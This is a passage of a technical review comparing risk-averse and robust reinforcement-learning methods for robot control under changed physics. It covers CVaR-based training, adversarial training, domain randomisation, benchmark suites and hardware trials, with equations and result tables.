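Domain randomisation gave the highest reward of all the methods when the designers varied the parameter that later changed in the test, even though training covered only the middle half of the test range. When they varied pole mass or ground friction instead, it was hardly better than standard training. RAMU's distortions did not target any particular parameter, yet they helped with changes in length and density, and RAMU was at least as safe as both versions of domain randomisation in four of the five tasks. Domain randomisation may therefore give a higher return when it is known which parameter will change, while RAMU is more useful when it isn't. The tests changed only one parameter per robot, so they don't show whether the same distortions would help with friction or delays.

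In adversarial training, a second policy sometimes took control of the robot to raise the cost. The resulting policies were about as safe as RAMU's, but such interference could be dangerous on a physical robot.

On the two running tasks, larger distortions made the policies safer across the changed environments but lowered their reward. The researchers chose a distortion size that gave good safety without a meaningful loss of reward. Because they used tests in changed environments to make this choice, the main results may be slightly too favourable.

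### Generating bad trajectories with a diffusion model

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses a learned model to invent difficult situations. Its method, AD-RRL, also trains in one simulator with default physics, and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store the data.
2. Train a diffusion model on the data. This is a neural network that turns random noise into a plausible trajectory by removing a little noise at a time. A second network learns to predict the trajectory's return.
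3. Generate trajectories of ten steps from recorded starting states. Each time the model removes noise, push the states in the direction that lowers the predicted return.
4. Update the policy on the generated trajectories.

To set the strength of the push, AD-RRL divides CVaR's limit of $1/\alpha$ equally among the $N$ rounds of noise removal, which gives a factor of $\alpha^{-1/N}$ per round. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten rounds, for example, the factor is 1.26 per round. If a round would normally draw from a bell curve with centre $m_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, the method moves the centre to

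$$m_i - c_i\,\Sigma_i\,g_i, \qquad c_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{N\, g_i^{\top}\Sigma_i\, g_i}},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the predicted return. At the new centre, the probability density is exactly $\alpha^{-1/N}$ times its old value. But half of the draws land further out in the bad direction, where the ratio is higher. The paper presents $1/\alpha$ as a strict limit, but this calculation shows that it is only a guide to the size of the push.

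The limit also applies to each ten-step segment, whereas ordinary CVaR sets one limit for a whole episode of up to 1,000 steps. Limiting each segment separately suits a lasting change in physics better, because every segment can be unfavourable. But the predicted return covers only ten steps, so the push may miss a change in posture that leads to a fall much later.

The researchers changed body mass, ground friction and gravity for the hopper and HalfCheetah, and mass and friction for the walker. They also varied motor strength in Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, and the masses and gravity in a pendulum task. The table gives average returns under default physics, with standard errors over five runs. AD-RRL builds on PolyGRAD by adding a push towards bad trajectories. M2TD3 trains against the worst parameter values in a set chosen beforehand.

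| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 | −3.97 ± 0.13 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 | −4.48 ± 0.13 |
| TRPO | 3,270 ± 273 | 2,015 ± 540 | 3,091 ± 268 | −6.22 ± 0.85 |
| Domain randomisation with PPO | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | −15.80 ± 1.44 |
| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.28 ± 5.75 |

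PPO and CPPO also scored below AD-RRL on these four tasks. When the physics changed, AD-RRL's plotted returns matched or beat those of the other methods almost everywhere. Some of those wins mean little, because M2TD3 never learned to hop properly. We can't judge from its low returns at other masses whether training against the worst parameters works.

PolyGRAD on the hopper is the most useful comparison. It scored slightly higher than AD-RRL under default physics but lower when the physics changed, so better default performance can't explain AD-RRL's advantage under changed physics. The main difference between the two methods is that AD-RRL steers its generated trajectories towards low returns. Testing a version of AD-RRL that steers them in random directions would show whether the trajectories need to be low-return or only varied. This matters because variety alone brought most of the benefit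 in RAMU.

AD-RRL's returns fell when some parameters changed a lot, for example when the pendulum's cart became much heavier. The researchers suspect that the generated trajectories stay plausible under the training physics and so rarely resemble extreme changes. When they gave the methods without a learned model twice as much training data, M2TD3 did better than AD-RRL on the walker under changed physics, although the two were equal under default physics. M2TD3 probably benefited again from having the relevant parameters specified in advance. AD-RRL took almost four days to train on a computing cluster, compared with half an hour on a laptop for PPO.

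### Caution that shrinks as data arrive

RAMU and AD-RRL distort the dynamics by an amount that the designer chooses. A *Bayesian* method derives its uncertainty from data. It starts with a distribution over possible parameter values and updates it after each observation, which gives the *posterior* distribution. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the posterior at every step. They prove that the resulting value lies, on average, below the true value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations. For a single decision, the gap is about

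$$\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one outcome, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The first factor is 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1.40 at 0.2 and 1.75 at 0.1.

Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know how often its risky route is blocked, and has found it blocked on a tenth of its trips so far. The return from a single trip has a standard deviation of 3. At level 0.2, the route's cautious value is about 7.7 after 10 trips, 8.6 after 100 and 8.9 after 1,000. The robot therefore chooses the safe route, worth 8, at first and switches to the risky one after about 18 observed trips. Its caution reflects uncertainty about the current blockage rate.

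This protects poorly against a later change. If the blockage rate rises to 0.3 after 1,000 trips, the risky route's true average drops to 7, but its cautious value is still 8.9. The robot then needs nearly 800 more trips before the new blockages outweigh the old data and it returns to the safe route. A large dataset from the nominal simulator would likewise remove caution about a changed torso mass.

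Wang and Zhou's experiments don't include a parameter shift. One uses Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares in which a player slides in unintended directions and may fall into holes. The player must learn the chance of slipping, the chance $p_h$ of escaping a hole on each attempt, and where the game restarts after a win. The comparison method, Thompson sampling, draws one plausible model from the posterior and follows the best policy for it. Over 500 repetitions, the risk-averse method at levels 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 lost less reward during learning than Thompson sampling.

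The best level of caution depended on how dangerous the holes were. It was $\alpha = 0.01$ when $p_h$ was 0.1, but $\alpha = 0.2$ when $p_h$ was 0.6 or 0.8. Strong caution could help early and hurt later, because a player who avoids holes doesn't find out that they are easy to leave. The comparison also mixes risk aversion with exploration. The method draws $1/\alpha$ models from the posterior, so a more cautious player's choices also vary less at random.

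### Learning from a fixed dataset

Papers on offline learning, which uses only a fixed dataset, often use "distribution shift" to mean the gap between the actions in the data and the actions the new policy selects. This gap exists even if the environment never changes, and it lets the policy exploit errors in the learned model or critic.

Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with these errors and with chance separately. Their method, O-RAAC, keeps the policy near the data by using a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset. A critic estimates the whole distribution of returns, and a second network makes a limited adjustment to each proposed action to raise the CVaR of the return. This adjustment makes the policy averse to the chance variation that the critic has learned.

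A simple car task shows the effect of the CVaR part. Driving fast gets the car to its goal sooner but risks a large penalty. The table compares RAAC, a version without the generative model, with the risk-neutral method D4PG.

| Method | CVaR at level 0.1 | Average return | Steps at risky speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAC | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| D4PG | 15.6 | 79.8 | 13 |

RAAC stayed below the risky speed, which tripled the CVaR but cut the average return by 40%. The fast car averages 15.6 in its worst tenth of episodes and about 87 in the rest. Its overall average would fall below RAAC's 48 only if episodes like those in the worst tenth made up more than about 55% of the total. RAAC therefore protects against a large rise in the rate of penalties, but if the rate only doubled, it would still average much less than the fast car. If heavier traffic slowed both cars equally, caution about speeding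 would bring no benefit.

Urpí and colleagues also tested O-RAAC under what they call natural distribution shifts and found that it performed well on average. They link this result to the dual form of risk measures, whose guarantee has the limits described earlier.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses risk aversion to address both chance variation in outcomes and uncertainty about the dynamics. Its method, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models of the same dynamics, whose predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. 1R2R then generates short trajectories from the ensemble, using the risk measure to make bad next states more likely. This makes an action look worse if its outcome varies by chance or if the models' predictions for it differ.

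A result for a one-dimensional state makes this precise. Suppose each model predicts a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the centres of these curves vary between models with standard deviation $\sigma_E$. If the value changes by $K$ per unit of the next state, its standard deviation is

$$|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

With $K = 1$, $\sigma_A = 3$ and $\sigma_E = 4$, the standard deviation is 5, and CVaR at level 0.1 lies 8.8 below the average. If more data removed all disagreement between the models, the standard deviation would drop to 3 and CVaR would lie 5.3 below the average. That remaining gap comes from chance, so more data wouldn't remove it, whereas the caution in Wang and Zhou's method does vanish with more data.

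In a one-decision example from Rigter and colleagues, plain training picks an action outside the data, where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. The action with the highest average reward in the data has a very uncertain outcome. Training for CVaR at level 0.1 avoids both actions and picks a more predictable one. In their larger experiments, 1R2R performed strongly on deterministic tasks and beat earlier risk-averse offline methods on tasks with chance events.

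Neither result shows that the policy can handle a different mass. If all the data come from a hopper with a torso mass of 6, the models in a good ensemble make similar predictions for that hopper, and the differences between their predictions don't measure the effect of changing the mass to 7. The policy does tend to avoid unfamiliar states, but a heavier torso can push the hopper into them anyway. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) points out that in model-based methods like this one, model errors can also grow as the program feeds predictions back into the model.

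### Models trained in several environments

If the data come from several environments, disagreement between models can reflect real differences in physics. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained an ensemble on environments that differed in one hidden property, such as the length of a pole. In a new environment, their method, CARL, used the ensemble to simulate many action sequences, carried out the first action of the best one and then planned again. It also kept training the models on data from the new environment, so most of the results measure cautious adaptation rather than zero-shot transfer.

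CARL has two versions. The reward version scores each plan by the worst half of its predicted returns, which ranks plans by CVaR at level 0.5. The state version uses the average return minus a very large penalty for predicted catastrophes, such as a car touching the edge of the road. To predict these, it needs training data with the catastrophic states labelled. The natural comparison is a planner that maximises the average return and uses the same kind of models and adaptation.

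Zhang and colleagues tested both versions far outside the training range:

| Task | Property | Training | Most extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Driving round a corner | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rotating two balls in a robotic hand | Ball size | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 |
| Running with a disabled joint | Which joint | Other joints | Front foot |

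The state version did slightly worse than the planner without caution on familiar poles and cars, but better as the pole got longer and the car wider. At the greatest car width, it was the only method that managed the turn. In the ball task, it dropped the balls less often at all six sizes and had a higher reward at five. Caution itself improved the driving, since even with identical model weights, the cautious planner drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while the other clipped the corner.

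The reward version, which is closer to the risk-averse training in the rest of the literature, had mixed results. It helped with the longest pole from the first episode. But with larger balls, it received less reward and dropped them more often than the planner without caution. On the running task, it reached a reward of about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for the planner without caution and about 1,400 for the state version.

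One reason may be that in the driving, pole and running tasks, a catastrophe ended the episode in the new environment but not during training. A runner whose head touched the floor in training could keep collecting reward, so low predicted returns were an unreliable warning of failure. This doesn't explain the result with the balls, because in training, too, dropping one ended the episode and brought a large penalty.

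In these tests, the hidden property that varied in training also changed afterwards, so the modelled uncertainty was at least of the right kind. Too much caution could still hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the predicted probability at which the state version counted a catastrophe from 50% to 25%, the car often failed to turn and sometimes hit parts of the road edge that it had never encountered in training.

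## Comparisons with standard training and other robust methods

Researchers ran most of the experiments so far to test their own methods, which they may have tuned more carefully than the rival methods. Independent tests avoid this problem. It also matters how risk aversion compares with other ways of preparing a policy for changed parameters, since a designer can choose among several.

### An outside test of EPOpt

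Packer and colleagues tested EPOpt, a method invented by other researchers that updates a policy only on the worst episodes from many simulators. The six test tasks were Hopper, HalfCheetah, Cart Pole, Acrobot, Mountain Car (getting a car to the top of a hill) and Pendulum (using a motor to hold a pendulum upright).

Each task has a fixed version with the default parameter values, a random version that draws them from a range around the defaults, and an extreme version that draws them from just outside that range. For example, the hopper's motor power is 0.75 in the fixed version, 0.6 to 0.9 in the random version, and 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.9 to 1.1 in the extreme version. In the extreme version, power, torso density and joint friction are all outside their random ranges at the same time. The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version struggles in the random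 version and fails in the extreme one.

They measured success by the share of episodes in which the policy reached a goal. The two robots had to walk 20 metres, the pole had to stay up for at least 195 of 200 steps, and the pendulum had to stay within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 steps. From these success rates they computed three scores:

- *Default*: training and testing on the fixed version.
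- *Interpolation*: training and testing on the random version.
- *Extrapolation*: a combination of three tests, namely fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme.

The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the three success rates,

$$\sqrt[3]{p_{\text{fixed}\to\text{random}}\; p_{\text{fixed}\to\text{extreme}}\; p_{\text{random}\to\text{extreme}}},$$

so a success rate of zero in one test makes the whole score zero.

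The researchers ran two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with and without EPOpt. They trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000. They repeated the whole procedure, including the search for good settings, five times. The table gives the averages over the six tasks for feed-forward networks, which react only to the current state.

| Training | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
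|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.14% | 76.63% | 63.72% |
| PPO | 78.22% | 70.57% | 48.37% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.46% | 7.68% | 2.35% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.40% | 85.15% | 59.26% |

According to the paper's abstract, standard algorithms generalise better than specialised ones, yet EPOpt raised all three of PPO's scores. The abstract's conclusion is based on three other results. EPOpt with A2C failed to learn most tasks even at the default parameters. RL², a method that uses memory to adapt to each environment, also trained poorly. Plain A2C had the highest extrapolation score.

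The verdict is fair as a warning about reliability, because combining EPOpt with an unsuitable algorithm produces a useless policy. But comparing A2C with EPOpt on PPO mixes the effect of risk aversion with the difference between A2C and PPO. The comparison closest to this report's question is PPO with and without EPOpt, and EPOpt did better there. With networks that had memory, PPO's extrapolation score was 22% and that of EPOpt with PPO was 10%. Neither had learned the tasks well at the default parameters, so those scores are little evidence about transfer.

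### One task decides the ranking

The results for individual tasks weaken both the case for EPOpt and the case against it. This table compares PPO with and without EPOpt, again for feed-forward networks.

| Task | Interpolation, PPO | Interpolation, EPOpt with PPO | Extrapolation, PPO | Extrapolation, EPOpt with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 72.8% | 69.2% | 64.9% | 65.1% |
| Cart Pole | 100.0% | 99.5% | 86.2% | 73.6% |
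| Mountain Car | 84.1% | 84.9% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| Pendulum | 31.8% | 77.3% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 95.0% | 99.3% | 38.5% | 53.4% |
| Hopper | 39.7% | 80.8% | 10.4% | 21.4% |

Pendulum alone accounts for most of the lead that EPOpt with PPO has over plain PPO in average extrapolation score, and for all of plain A2C's lead over EPOpt. PPO had a 0% success rate on Pendulum even at the default length and mass, so its extrapolation score of zero is expected. Without Pendulum, EPOpt with PPO averages 60.2% and PPO averages 58.0%, which cuts EPOpt's lead from eleven points to two. Plain A2C, which ranked first with Pendulum included, drops to 58.4%, behind EPOpt with PPO.

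On the other tasks, EPOpt extrapolated better on HalfCheetah and the hopper and worse on Cart Pole, but each difference was less than twice its standard error.

The extrapolation score is also a poor test of aversion to bad parameters. Two of its three components train on the fixed version, where every episode has the same parameter values, as in the single-simulator experiments. Only the third, which trains on the random version and tests on the extreme one, can train EPOpt to be averse to bad parameters, and the published score combines it with the other two.

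Interpolation is more informative because training covers varied parameters. On the hopper, EPOpt raised the success rate from PPO's 40% to 81%, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. This result agrees with the original EPOpt experiment, although Packer and colleagues used a different simulator, algorithm and measure of success. On the fixed version of the hopper, EPOpt did worse than PPO, at 59% against 86%. The spread between its five runs suggests that two failed completely.

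Even the hopper result may not come from risk aversion alone. EPOpt used $\alpha = 1$ for its first 100 rounds, which took up 10,000 of the 15,000 episodes. In the remaining 50 rounds, it updated the policy on 10 of every 100 episodes, or 500 in total. It also collected 100 complete episodes before each update, whereas plain PPO updated after 128 to 512 steps, which can be less than one episode. Larger batches give PPO a steadier learning signal. A version of EPOpt that kept $\alpha = 1$ throughout would separate the effect of risk aversion from that of batch size, but the study doesn't include one.

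Another difficulty is that parameter values far from the default don't always make a task harder, and caution helps little when they make it easier. In Mountain Car, both versions of PPO succeeded more often in extrapolation than in interpolation. Packer and colleagues found that the extreme version contains many cases in which the car gets a very strong push and reaches the top easily.

Standard training can also produce cautious policies when the parameters vary. Trained with A2C in the random and extreme versions, the HalfCheetah robot developed a forward-leaning gait with short, stiff steps. It ran more slowly than the robot trained in the fixed version, but it was harder to knock over.

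### Training against the worst mass

CVaR lies between the average and the worst case. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods for all three under changes in mass. Domain randomisation represented the average, EPOpt represented CVaR, and their own method, RH-UCRL, represented the worst case. RH-UCRL learns a model of the dynamics and trains the policy against an adversary. In the mass experiment, the adversary can only choose a mass before the episode and can't react to what the robot does during it.

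The model predicts a next state $\mu$ together with a margin of error $\sigma$. RH-UCRL treats all next states of the form

$$\mu + c\,\eta\,\sigma, \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1,$$

as plausible, where $c$ is a constant that sets the confidence level. It chooses the robot's policy under the most favourable values of $\eta$, which encourages the robot to try actions whose results are still uncertain. It chooses the adversary's mass under the least favourable values, so that training also explores masses that might turn out to be harmful. The margin shrinks as data arrive. At the end, the method returns the policy with the best pessimistic estimate.

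Curi and colleagues tested the policies at different masses on six simulated robots. RH-UCRL's return stayed almost constant on all but the two-legged walker. A version without the adversary, which trained only at the nominal mass, got worse as the mass changed, most clearly on HalfCheetah.

This comparison doesn't establish that worst-case training prepares a policy better than CVaR does. Domain randomisation and EPOpt learn without a model and need far more data, but they had only 1,000 episodes, enough for about four of the 200 training rounds in the original EPOpt experiments. The comparison is relevant to someone training on a physical machine, where every episode is expensive, but a fast simulator would not have the data shortage that held back EPOpt. In their discussion, Curi and colleagues compare RH-UCRL with the other methods but do not compare EPOpt with domain randomisation, the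 pair that would isolate risk aversion.

One of their simplified versions failed because its adversary did not explore. On the inverted pendulum, the adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never changed it, so the policy learned to handle only that mass and did badly with others. EPOpt could have a similar problem if nearly all of its worst episodes came from one corner of the parameter range.

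### One training distribution and eleven others

The grid world of Enders and colleagues allows a comparison of risk-averse training with two other kinds of protection. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid, collects items that appear at random and carries them one at a time to a fixed target. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, each delivery adds 15, and an item disappears after ten steps. The researchers trained the agent on one probability distribution for where items appear, then tested it on that distribution and eleven others. Only the rate at which items appear in each cell changes, while the rules of the grid stay the same.

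Each policy's score compares its earnings with two reference points. A score of 0% matches a simple greedy rule that heads for the most profitable item, and 100% matches a risk-neutral policy trained on the shifted distribution. For instance, if the greedy rule earned 1,000 and the risk-neutral policy earned 1,050, a policy that earned 1,010 would score 20%.

| Training | Average score on the eleven shifted distributions |
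|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 20% |
| Entropic risk | up to 53% |
| Entropy regularisation | up to 60% |
| Altered training data | about 60% to 80% |

Risk aversion closed much of the gap, but the two alternatives did better. The researchers altered the training data by moving some of the items to uniformly random cells. The range in the table applies when they moved at least 40% of the items. Every cell then receives at least 1.6% of all items, so the policy gets some practice everywhere. This is the most direct remedy, but the designer must be able to change the training environment and have some idea of what will differ later. Here the researchers altered the same feature that shifted in the tests.

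The ranking was different on the training distribution. Entropy regularisation lowered performance because the policy kept choosing some actions at random. Small amounts of altered data helped slightly, but larger amounts hurt performance because the policy increasingly prepared for items in the wrong places. Risk-averse training avoids both problems because it leaves the data unchanged and doesn't force the final policy to act randomly.

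More surprisingly, the risk-averse policies also beat the risk-neutral one on the training distribution. No policy can have a higher average return there than a perfectly trained risk-neutral policy, so risk-neutral training must have missed the best policy. Enders and colleagues explain this with an approximation that holds for $\beta$ close to zero:

$$\mathrm{EntRM}_\beta(R) \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[R].$$

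A negative $\beta$ penalises variance, and less variable returns can help the algorithm settle on a better policy. Part of the improvement from 20% to 53% may therefore come from better learning in general rather than greater robustness.

The algorithm's design is another reason for doubt. Entropic risk should weight all possible next states exponentially, so that unlucky places for new items count more. The first version of the algorithm did this but was numerically unstable. The final version uses the single next state recorded in the data and applies the exponential weighting only to the policy's own next actions, so over many updates the critic takes an ordinary average over next states. If the next state is worth 4 or 0 with equal probability, its entropic value at $\beta = -1$ is about 0.67, but the critic learns the plain average of 2.

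The policies in the experiment were therefore averse to the randomness of their own actions but neutral about randomness in where items appear. Enders and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut gives a biased estimate and kept it because it worked well. But the theoretical link between entropic risk and changed probabilities can't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the policy, like the robot on the ledge, learned to avoid states where a random action would lose a lot of reward.

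The 53% figure is also the best over several values of $\beta$, reached at $\beta = -2$ with rewards rescaled by their standard deviation. Stronger risk aversion gave worse and less stable results, and training eventually collapsed. For each setting, the researchers tested only the best of three training runs, which hides how much the runs differed. Combining risk aversion with entropy regularisation brought no further gain.

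### Adversaries and random actions

Adversarial training deliberately creates difficult conditions rather than leaving them to chance. The best-known version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. A second policy pushes the robot with limited force, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two policies train in turns, so the pushes keep targeting the robot's current weaknesses. For example, *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) describes a one-legged robot whose adversary pushes against its foot.

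A robot that withstands such pushes may also cope with a heavier body. Unlike CVaR, the adversary can create situations that would never occur by chance in the nominal simulator. But the protection depends on what the designer allows the adversary to do. For example, a force on the foot may imitate a slippery floor quite well but would hardly reproduce the effect of a delayed motor command.

Both players in RARL maximise their average reward, so the method is risk-neutral towards any remaining random variation. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) made the main policy risk-averse and the adversary risk-seeking, measuring risk by the disagreement within an ensemble of value networks. In a simulated driving task, their cars crashed much less often than cars trained without an adversary, a difference that reflects both the adversary and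 the risk aversion.

Maximum-entropy training, the general form of entropy regularisation, seeks robustness in a different way. Its bonus for random actions keeps several good options in use. Enders and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Eysenbach and Levine that this can make a policy robust to a changed environment. A single decision shows why. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability of action $a$, $r(a)$ its average reward and $\tau$ the weight of the bonus. The objective then has two equal forms:

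$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \tau\log\pi(a)\big] = \min_q \sum_a \pi(a)\big[r(a) - \tau\log q(a)\big],$$

where $q$ can be any probability distribution over the actions. On the right, an imaginary opponent decides how much extra reward each action brings. The opponent gives the least to the actions that the policy uses most. A policy that always takes the same action gets no extra reward at all, whereas one that spreads its choices always gets some. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$.

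The delivery robot's risky route has an average return of 9 in training, and its safe route returns 8. With $\tau = 1$, the maximum-entropy policy takes the risky route 73% of the time. The table compares this policy's average return with those of a policy that always takes the risky route and one that always takes the safe route.

| Policy | As in training | Blockage rate rises to 0.3 | Roadworks on the safe route |
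|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, always risky | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| CVaR at level 0.2, always safe | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Maximum entropy, mixed | 8.73 | 7.27 | 7.66 |

The mixed policy's lowest value is higher than that of either alternative, although the policy is not the best in any column. The robot experienced blockages in training, and risk aversion protects better against an increase in them. The mixture also limits the damage from roadworks, which the robot never experienced in training.

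Soft actor-critic includes an entropy bonus, which is itself a source of robustness. Testing risk-averse PPO against ordinary soft actor-critic would therefore compare two sources of robustness. Enders and colleagues avoided this by switching the bonus off partway through training in both the risk-neutral and the risk-averse version.

### What the benchmark suites include

The main benchmark suites for robust reinforcement learning include few tests of risk aversion. Such suites should be well suited to these tests because they run many methods on the same tasks with the same parameter changes.

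In the RRLS suite, Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods, all built on the standard algorithm TD3, on five simulated robots. They varied three parameters at once over a regular grid and trained each method for five million steps with ten seeds. One method, NR-MDP, uses an adversary that alters the robot's actions. The scores in the table are scaled so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3, which trains against the worst parameter values, gets 1.

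| Method | Return at the worst parameter values | Average return over all values |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 at default parameters | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

In RRLS, domain randomisation had the best average return on every robot, and M2TD3 had the best worst-case return on four of the five. RARL was better than standard training in the worst case but worse on average. CVaR methods optimise a measure between the average and the worst case, but RRLS doesn't test any.

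Zouitine and colleagues group risk-averse methods with robust methods that train only in the nominal simulator. They left this whole group out of their suite because such methods can't learn from other parameter values and so perform worse. This objection is reasonable for CPPO, which adds a CVaR constraint to PPO and trains in one simulator. EPOpt, however, trains on the whole range of parameter values and would fit into the suite.

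The results also depend on details of the test. RRLS varies the hopper's torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0, but the default is 3.53, so a policy from standard training is tested only on torsos lighter than the one it trained with. M2TD3 had the best worst-case score on the hopper in RRLS, but it never learned to hop properly in the experiments of *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. That failure may therefore have come from how it was trained there.

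Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 suite by Gu and colleagues, covers more than sixty tasks and can use a language model as the adversary. The researchers benchmarked standard, robust, safe and multi-agent methods, but had no separate category for risk-averse ones. Current algorithms often fell short on difficult tasks, even when only one part of the process was disturbed. The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both suites as promising but young, with limited adoption.

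*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and larger comparison. The library contains 17 robust methods and six standard ones, and the main experiment tests 20 of these under 220 changed conditions. Robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the smallest changes and 5.1 points higher under the largest, on a scale where 100 is roughly the level of a good reference policy. The library does not include EPOpt. Its only method with an explicit risk measure is RAMU, which distorts recorded movements, and the main experiment does not test it.

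Chen and colleagues show how much a result depends on the comparison policy. One group of methods, which generate training data with a learned model, beat the average standard method by 9.8 points but beat the algorithm they were built on by only 2.5 (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Most of their apparent robustness came from a good starting algorithm. The EPOpt results with PPO and A2C also depend on the comparison policy.

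A version of domain randomisation built on soft actor-critic also did well, coming first in hopper tests with changed dynamics and with delays. Its training had varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by only 10% in either direction, and had not included delays. Risk-averse training is worth the extra effort only if it improves on this kind of policy.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues rebuilt RAMU on PPO and compared it with four other methods over three seeds, using a walking humanoid robot and a robot arm that opens a drawer. SPiDR, which trains with varied parameters and adds a penalty where the predictions of models with different parameters differ, most consistently combined good performance with safety. On the drawer task, SPiDR and domain randomisation both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within the limit in 84% of episodes,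 compared with none for domain randomisation.

The experiment does not compare RAMU with the other methods on equal terms. RAMU and plain PPO trained only at the default parameters, while the other three methods trained on varied conditions. Plain PPO is the closest match, but it had no safety budget, unlike RAMU. The experiment lacks a control policy trained with PPO under the same safety budget but without distorted movements, like the standard safe learning in RAMU's original experiments. A second control, with the distortions but equal weights, would show how much of any remaining difference comes from risk aversion.

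## Evidence from physical robots and robot navigation

The experiments described so far took place in simulation, where researchers choose what changes and can run thousands of episodes. When a policy moves to a physical robot, mass, friction, motor response and delays all change at once, and the robot is also subject to effects that the simulator lacks. Nobody knows the exact size of the shift, so researchers can rarely trace a failure to one parameter.

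Trials are also few. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a humanoid robot succeeded in 10 of 10 trials on stepping stones and in 9 of 10 each on stairs, gaps and beams. One more failure would have lowered any of these rates by ten percentage points. The researchers trained this policy with PPO and a learned model of the surroundings, so success on a robot is not in itself evidence that risk aversion helps. Such evidence requires comparing risk-averse and risk-neutral policies on the same robot after the same randomised training.

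### EPOpt on two laboratory machines

*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) tested EPOpt on two machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. It compared EPOpt with PPO trained only in the nominal simulator, and with the paper's own method, SPOTA, which maximises the average return over randomised simulators. SPOTA keeps training on more simulators until it estimates that the policy would lose little return in another one from the same distribution.

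Each policy had 40 runs on the physical ball balancer and 10 on the physical cart-pole. PPO solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded in only 2 of the ball-balancer runs and none of the cart-pole runs. EPOpt and SPOTA transferred in most cases. Muratore and colleagues credit randomised training for this and don't claim that either method beat the other on the physical robots. Since SPOTA is risk-neutral, risk aversion was not necessary for the transfer. In simulation, EPOpt's return was somewhat lower at the default parameters but higher in difficult cases such as low friction.

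All the policies performed worse with the real pole than with the real ball. The researchers suspect this was due to effects missing from their simulator, such as heavy wear on the plastic gear that drives the cart.

### A four-legged robot on a ramp and on turf

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* provides the closest comparison on hardware. It compares two risk-averse policies with PPO on a Unitree Go2 robot, all trained with the same randomisation. The robot walked on flat ground, over a ramp, and on turf that hid soft cones 11 cm high. On the turf, a run counted as a success if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds.

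| Terrain | Policy | Success rate | Time (s) | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 100% | 18.0 | 1.05 |
| Flat | $\alpha = 0.25$ | 100% | 15.0 | 1.31 |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 12.0 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 55% | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| Ramp | $\alpha = 0.25$ | 70% | 12.5 | 1.32 |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 7.4 | 1.18 |
| Turf | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 85% | 77.0 | 1.01 |
| Turf | $\alpha = 0.25$ | 60% | 59.2 | 1.14 |
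| Turf | PPO | 55% | 64.2 | 1.09 |

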